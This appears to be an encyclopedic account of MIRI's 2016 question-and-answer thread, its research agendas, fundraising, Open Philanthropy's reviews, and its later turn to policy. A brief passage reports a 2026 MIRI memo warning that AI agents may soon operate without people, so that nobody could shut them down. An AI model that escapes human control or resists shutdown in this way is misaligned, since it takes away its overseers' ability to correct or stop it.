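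The reader had asked about an old description of MIRI's chances as "medium". Soares thought the word came from discussions of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about whether a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should outweigh everything else. In those discussions, even 1% could count as medium compared with the odds of winning a lottery, so donors could easily have misread the word.

Soares is more pessimistic now. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

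### Adoption by AI companies

In a follow-up, a reader asked Soares how his estimate would change if he had all the resources he needed but could not affect the course of the AI field. Soares said he wasn't sure he understood the question, because most of what he thought necessary was meant to change that course. MIRI's success therefore depended on what others did with its results.

Asked whether MIRI would send a solution to every AI developer, build its own AI or ask for a law, Bourgon said it would depend on the kind of result and on how dangerous it was to share, because a design for an AI that people can align might also help someone build a misaligned one. But he was fairly confident that leading teams would eagerly adopt a tool if an expert could easily see that it was useful. He said that MIRI had good relationships with many of these teams, that most of them were fairly safety-conscious,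 and that "AI scientists tend to be reasonable people".

His prediction applied only to tools that clearly worked, and MIRI never produced one. The evidence since then is mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". However, MIRI has noted that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have called for a potential slowdown. Many people in the industry seem to share MIRI's worries, as Bourgon expected. But he said little about competition, which can make a company hurry even if its scientists would rather be careful.

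Bourgon also did not think a law requiring every AGI to be built in a certain way was feasible. Ideally, he wanted the world to coordinate, perhaps through a single joint project, so that only one team would need to adopt the tools. None of MIRI's answers in the thread proposed stopping AI development.

The LessWrong user robo (2024) later criticised this attitude in the wider AI safety movement. In *robo's Shortform*, robo wrote that from 2013 to 2023 the movement's members had tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and had considered it gauche to ask governments for a ban. The criticism fits MIRI in 2016 fairly well, though the law Bourgon rejected would have prescribed a design, and such a law is much harder to write than a ban.

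### Outreach and OpenAI

Bensinger said that since 2013 MIRI's outreach had shifted towards talking with AI groups and preparing research collaborations, and away from spreading general ideas about safety among intellectuals and futurists. He said researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed than MIRI to persuade sceptics. In 2014 and 2015 MIRI had been less sure that other groups would come along to do this.

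OpenAI was less than a year old at the time. Bensinger said that OpenAI, like DeepMind, worked mainly on making AI more capable but had an unusual interest in long-term safety. He said its existence had made MIRI more confident about scaling back outreach to sceptics, and that the growing interest in safety at OpenAI and Google was one reason for the machine learning agenda. More money for AI research also meant AGI might come sooner, so MIRI gave slightly more attention to work that would help in that case.

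He also saw a serious risk in having more leading AI organisations, because it created more opportunities for conflicts and arms races. He hoped that OpenAI, as a nonprofit that said it wanted organisations to collaborate, might mediate between them. His worry has proved much more accurate than his hope, since OpenAI is now one of the main competitors.

### Whose values

The staff gave little priority to choosing an AI's ultimate goals. Soares was much more worried that scientists would learn to build misaligned AGI well before aligned AGI. Bensinger said the first AGI systems should have limited abilities and modest goals, to make catastrophic accidents less likely.

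He thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was a plausible aim for the very long run. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. When a reader asked whether this would include the values of the Islamic State, Bensinger replied that extremists' welfare matters too, and that many of their views might not survive better knowledge. Including everyone would also give rival groups less reason to fight over whose values count. His answer assumes that people's views would move closer together if they knew more, and that there is a reasonable way to combine the views that don't. He admitted that CEV was very difficult to implement.

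Bensinger was also fairly sure that everyone at MIRI valued all sentient life, including sentient animals and any sentient machines.

A lawyer suggested teaching AI systems values from the law. A MIRI staff member agreed that the law contains a lot of information about what people want, but said the harder problem was designing a system that learns the law's intent, not just its wording. Such a system also has to accept correction before it has finished learning.

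### Questions without a reply

MIRI's staff did not answer the questions about misuse, AGI from Google within five years and strong AI a year away. They also left some follow-up questions unanswered. One reader asked whether the strategic knowledge that Benson-Tilsen valued meant MIRI's publications on forecasting, and got no reply. Bensinger replied at length about OpenAI but did not say what would persuade it and MIRI to merge.

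The question about strong AI being a year away was the most important, because MIRI's plan needed time for research and for others to adopt it. Taylor's agenda was a response to a 20-year deadline, and the thread contains no plan for a much shorter one. MIRI's answer now is that governments should stop the development of superintelligence.

### Changes of strategy, 2017 to 2026

In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. AI research had more money and talent, and the success of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo suggested that existing methods met surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up. The researchers had no consensus, and together they still gave medium-to-high probability to scenarios without AGI by 2035. But they now put more weight on AGI resembling present-day machine learning, as Taylor's agenda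 assumed.

MIRI nevertheless reduced its work on the agenda that same year. It said it still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers working on the agenda moved on to other projects, on good terms. Taylor had already been working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on how prediction methods might produce misaligned parts, a question closer to the agent foundations work. The agenda was therefore a major part of MIRI's research for only about a year.

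In 2017, MIRI started new projects that relied more on programming and experiments. It kept many of the results private to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner and to spare researchers from having to weigh the dangers of publishing each result. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this research push had "largely failed" and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Because of the secrecy, other researchers could learn little from the failure, though keeping the results private may have been sensible if they were dangerous.

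After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI changed direction in 2023 and explained the change in 2024. It put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and politicians had been more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. One dissenter at MIRI argued that research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation.

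In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) named policymakers as its main audience. It asked governments and AI laboratories to prepare an "off-switch" so they could shut down AI development if they later decided to. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Later that year, MIRI's governance researchers published a sample treaty for a global halt. They also compared four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

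MIRI now does much more outreach than Bensinger planned in 2016. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope of reaching readers who don't yet worry about extinction. Bourgon, who had thought a law on AGI design was infeasible, is now chief executive and campaigns for an international treaty. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research at the end of 2025. In an autumn 2026 memo, it warned that AI agents would probably soon be able to operate without people, so that nobody could simply shut them down.

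In November 2026, MIRI started an advertising campaign against superintelligence and planned to show a video in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) approved of the spending but doubted that the video would persuade newcomers, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would threaten anyone. Another LessWrong user thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

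## Hiring, funding and how outsiders could judge the work

MIRI needed more researchers to carry out its plans and money to pay them. It also had to persuade donors that the research was worth funding, though many of them probably could not check its mathematics.

### Whom MIRI wanted to hire

Soares largely agreed with Taylor that the ideal researcher can turn philosophical problems into mathematics. He added that this person has their own view of what it would take to design aligned AI, and that the view holds up when others question it. Such a person picks problems that lead towards solving the whole alignment problem, even if other problems look more interesting. Taylor didn't think MIRI's researchers knew much that other AI researchers didn't, since most of the relevant work was public.

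Few people fit this description, and MIRI narrowed the pool further. In its review of 2017, MIRI said it used to require new researchers to match its own research taste extremely closely. Candidates therefore had to think independently about the problem and also agree with MIRI about which questions were worth asking.

Bourgon said MIRI would probably next hire research fellows, who had permanent full-time posts, and assistant research fellows, who had junior posts lasting one or two years. Two new research fellows, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, had already signed on. Both would work mainly on agent foundations, so he hoped to hire the next couple of people for the machine learning agenda. The medium-term goal was a research team of 13 to 17. He didn't expect a team of that size to need many more administrative staff.

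Topher Halquist asked through Facebook whether MIRI had considered hiring a more senior mathematician to supervise its researchers. A staff member replied that MIRI had decided against it because a lack of supervision was not holding the research back. The staff member had not found that senior mathematicians were more likely to have the right mathematical intuitions, but would happily hire any who had them.

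Bourgon also compared the job with a university post, where most faculty have to apply for grants, teach, supervise students and sit on committees. MIRI's researchers did little of this, and its operations staff formatted and submitted their papers, booked their conference travel and provided food at the office. Full-time staff typically worked 40 to 50 hours a week, though some might work 60 to 100 at busy times. Bourgon didn't put much weight on these figures, partly because it is hard to compare 80 hours on a problem someone loves with 40 hours of gruelling tasks.

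MIRI's researchers were also under less pressure than academics to publish, which left outsiders with less to judge them by. Soares said the work rarely suited standard journals because MIRI chose topics that academics were unlikely to study and approached them from an unusual angle. In decision theory, for example, philosophers often ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, while MIRI often asked how to program a deterministic robot to solve the same problem reliably. MIRI still published some of its work, including two papers at a leading AI conference that year, and Bensinger said it was submitting the logical induction paper too. But he wrote under the fundraising post that it made no sense for an institute outside academia to recreate the pressure to publish.

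### Too much writing and too few writers

When a reader asked about the year's biggest mistake, Soares said MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. In its August strategy post, MIRI (2016) said that writing and coordinating with other researchers had taken up large parts of the first half of the year. MIRI had few people who could write technical papers quickly, so the work took up its researchers' time, and the staff kept telling readers that they needed people who could write. Soares wrote fast, so he stayed closely involved in the papers to free the researchers for other work.

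MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) cited time spent writing as one reason for slow progress on the problems in the machine learning agenda, and said MIRI would spend less time on papers in 2017. MIRI acknowledged that the secrecy it adopted that year also saved writing time.

Soares said in MIRI's fundraising case that most of the ideas that set its approach apart were still not written up. MIRI had spent a lot of time on papers and proposals but had left out much of the explanation of why it chose the problems it worked on, which was what a funder most needed to know.

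Bourgon named a different mistake. He had not delegated enough after becoming chief operating officer, which set some projects back by a few months.

### What outsiders could do

Readers who wanted to help could offer to write, apply for a research post or give money. In 2016 MIRI ran nine research workshops and a summer fellows programme, and supported dozens of MIRIx events, including those of a discussion group in Cambridge. These activities could lead to a job. Demski, for example, had been a MIRI research associate and taken part in its summer programme before it hired him.

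Bourgon listed researchers outside MIRI for readers to follow, including Stuart Russell and his new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the safety teams at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The list also included the researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Four of them, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, had also been technical advisers to Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI, and had contributed to its critical assessment of MIRI's research.

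### The fundraiser and the hiring plan

MIRI began its 2016 fundraiser with enough money for about 14 months. MIRI (2016) set three targets on its fundraiser page. With $750,000 it could grow with some caution, and with $1 million it could take more risks in hiring. Money beyond $1.25 million would make little difference to its plans for 2017.

Donors gave about $589,000. In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), Soares guessed that many people were waiting until the end of the year to donate, because MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter fundraisers with one in the autumn. He said MIRI could not afford a three-month trial for every researcher it wanted to test. An extra $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial over the next 18 months.

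His guess about the donors was probably right. They closed the gap of about $160,000 by 22 December. MIRI received about $430,000 that month, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when it ran winter fundraisers.

MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, 44% more than in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson gave $300,000, which together exceeded the whole increase of about $701,000. Everyone else gave slightly less than MIRI's total income in 2015. That is a respectable result after a critical review, but it doesn't show that MIRI's wider base of donors was growing quickly.

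The hiring plan went less well. MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows in September 2016 and still had seven in March 2017. It then expected to reach ten within three or four months. In 2017 it hired Demski, Benson-Tilsen, who had been a contractor, and several others. Bárász is not among the hires MIRI named for that year. The researchers on the machine learning agenda, which Bourgon had wanted to expand, moved on to other projects.

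In December 2017, MIRI (2017) said that more research staff than usual had left, so the team had grown less than budgeted. It replaced the goal of 13 to 17 researchers with a plan to hire about ten new research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and to keep growing after that. MIRI raised about $5.85 million in 2017, more than 2.5 times as much as in 2016. Much of it arrived too late to affect that year's hiring, but funding was no longer the main limit on growth.

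### What a layperson could look at

One reader asked how someone with only college-level mathematics should evaluate MIRI. Bensinger knew of no simple rule and suggested looking for "lots of separate lines of indirect evidence". He split the question into whether MIRI was working on the right problems and whether it was making reasonable progress on them.

As evidence that MIRI had chosen the right problems, he said that Russell's group was interested in some of the same topics, including corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded AI safety research, had given the agent foundations agenda one of its larger grants. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also overlapped with MIRI's interests. But much of the agent foundations agenda consisted of logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about smarter systems, which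 Open Philanthropy's advisers did not think were likely to matter for safety.

As a sign of progress, Bensinger mentioned that an outside reviewer had praised MIRI's paper on the proof system HOL. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered logical induction important, and a top conference had accepted another MIRI paper. But Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by some of the results that led to logical induction, and no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's decision theory in any significant way.

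The list is candid, but a layperson would find it hard to use. Several items on both sides came from a single review, so they were not really independent evidence. MIRI itself partly supported another item, joint work on corrigibility by DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. A layperson would also have to weigh Aaronson's praise against the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers, which is almost as hard as judging the research.

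### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had put much more effort into answering the same questions. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy and sent them to Open Philanthropy. Four were about logical uncertainty, including the still unpublished logical induction result, and the fifth was the HOL paper. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute.

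Two of the four technical advisers examined each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey instead heard a presentation and wrote reviews. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. Finally, the advisers and decision-makers met for a day to compare impressions.

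They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as the main exception. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. MIRI's staff had turned down the idea of a senior supervisor and evidently disagreed about how much supervision would help.

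Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, for several reasons:

- Its own verdict was uncertain, since few people were qualified to judge the work. Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.
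- The grant might bring more people and a wider range of ideas into a neglected field.
- The research might improve, especially with the new machine learning agenda.
- MIRI had done much to describe and publicise the alignment problem when few others were discussing it.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

Besides its concerns about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from Taylor, very little practical experience of machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. In the thread, Soares said that some prominent AI researchers had long agreed with the safety concerns but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He did not suggest that MIRI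 was part of the reason.

### Soares's explanation of the disagreement

A reader asked Soares for the main points of disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers. He replied that the two sides also disagreed about what those points were. He thought many of their differences came from mathematical intuitions that neither side could yet state precisely.

Soares could be more specific about his disagreement with Christiano, which was over how difficult it would be to align an AI system without a correct theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. Soares expected it to be very difficult. In the fundraising case, he argued that people could align only a small share of the possible designs for smarter-than-human AI, and that developers would probably not find one of these unless they understood how their systems reasoned. If developers could succeed with less understanding, as Christiano seems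 to have thought, MIRI's theoretical work was less urgent. Both men considered this disagreement one of the central reasons they worked on different projects, but Soares said that some other advisers didn't see it as a main reason to accept or reject MIRI's research.

Soares found Dewey's doubts more surprising. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and knew the field well, and they had spent a lot of time trying to understand each other. Soares later wrote that he had handled these discussions badly. Dewey had asked questions such as what would go wrong in an advanced AI system if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems by looking for specific failures. When Dewey summarized what he had learned partway through the review, Soares discovered that Dewey had misunderstood many of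 his ideas.

### Gregory Lewis's criticism

Lewis, commenting under the fundraising post, thought there was a simpler explanation. He worried that MIRI's research would not do much to reduce AI risk and that it was not very good. The first worried him less, because a variety of approaches seemed useful in such a poorly understood field. He considered the graduate-student comparison harsh, since it covered only a selection of papers. But two former collaborators had taken part in the evaluation, one of whom had spent 100 hours on the work, and he found it hard to imagine a fairer one. He wrote that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, its chances of convincing the wider AI community looked grim.

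Soares admitted that two of the papers were technically unimpressive. Garrabrant and his co-authors had finished the proof in one of them in less than a week. Soares was impressed by how Garrabrant had worked out what to prove, which a reviewer who looked only at the difficulty of the proofs would have missed. Garrabrant had identified two abilities that a good reasoner needs. One is to respect the logical links between statements, such as when one theorem would prove or disprove another. The other is to learn from patterns, such as when a claim resembles many others that turned out to be true. He noticed that the obvious way of getting the first ability made the second impossible. Each paper gave a method for one ability, and logical induction later combined them.

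Lewis replied that MIRI should have sent the papers most likely to impress academics. Soares said MIRI had sent one such paper, but that Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria. He had also warned Open Philanthropy that he saw only an 8% chance of outside reviewers calling one of the two weaker papers good, and a 20% chance for the other. He meant that the papers were weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy took him to mean only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and still gave weight to its own advisers' opinions of the papers.

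The forecasts were correct, but they don't settle the argument, because Soares would have expected poor reviews whether the papers' value was hard to see or they had little value. His account of Garrabrant's reasoning is better evidence, because that reasoning did lead to logical induction. Even so, Lewis was right that donors could not be expected to rely on MIRI's own account of its insights. He wanted MIRI to produce results that outsiders could recognise, such as good papers and respect from other researchers, in proportion to its budget of about $2 million a year.

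Soares called this a reasonable position. He said cautious donors were right to wait for clearer successes, while donors who accepted more risk and trusted MIRI's mathematical intuitions might reasonably give now. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, a first-time donor partly agreed with Open Philanthropy's review but was more positive about the work overall and thought MIRI was starting to explain it better. That December, Dewey and his colleague Nick Beckstead, who had led the grant investigation, named MIRI as one of ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

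### The bet and the 2017 grant

During the exchange, Lewis mentioned that he had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money. Lewis wrote that MIRI was apparently doing better than he had thought.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called it by far the largest contribution it had received. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety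 grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

The review did more to answer Lewis's worry about the quality of the work than his worry about its usefulness. Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make such a large grant on the basis of one review, and that it was still sceptical of the research after considering its advisers' opinions and arguments. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same in 2019, when it gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and it recommended a further $7,703,750 in 2020.
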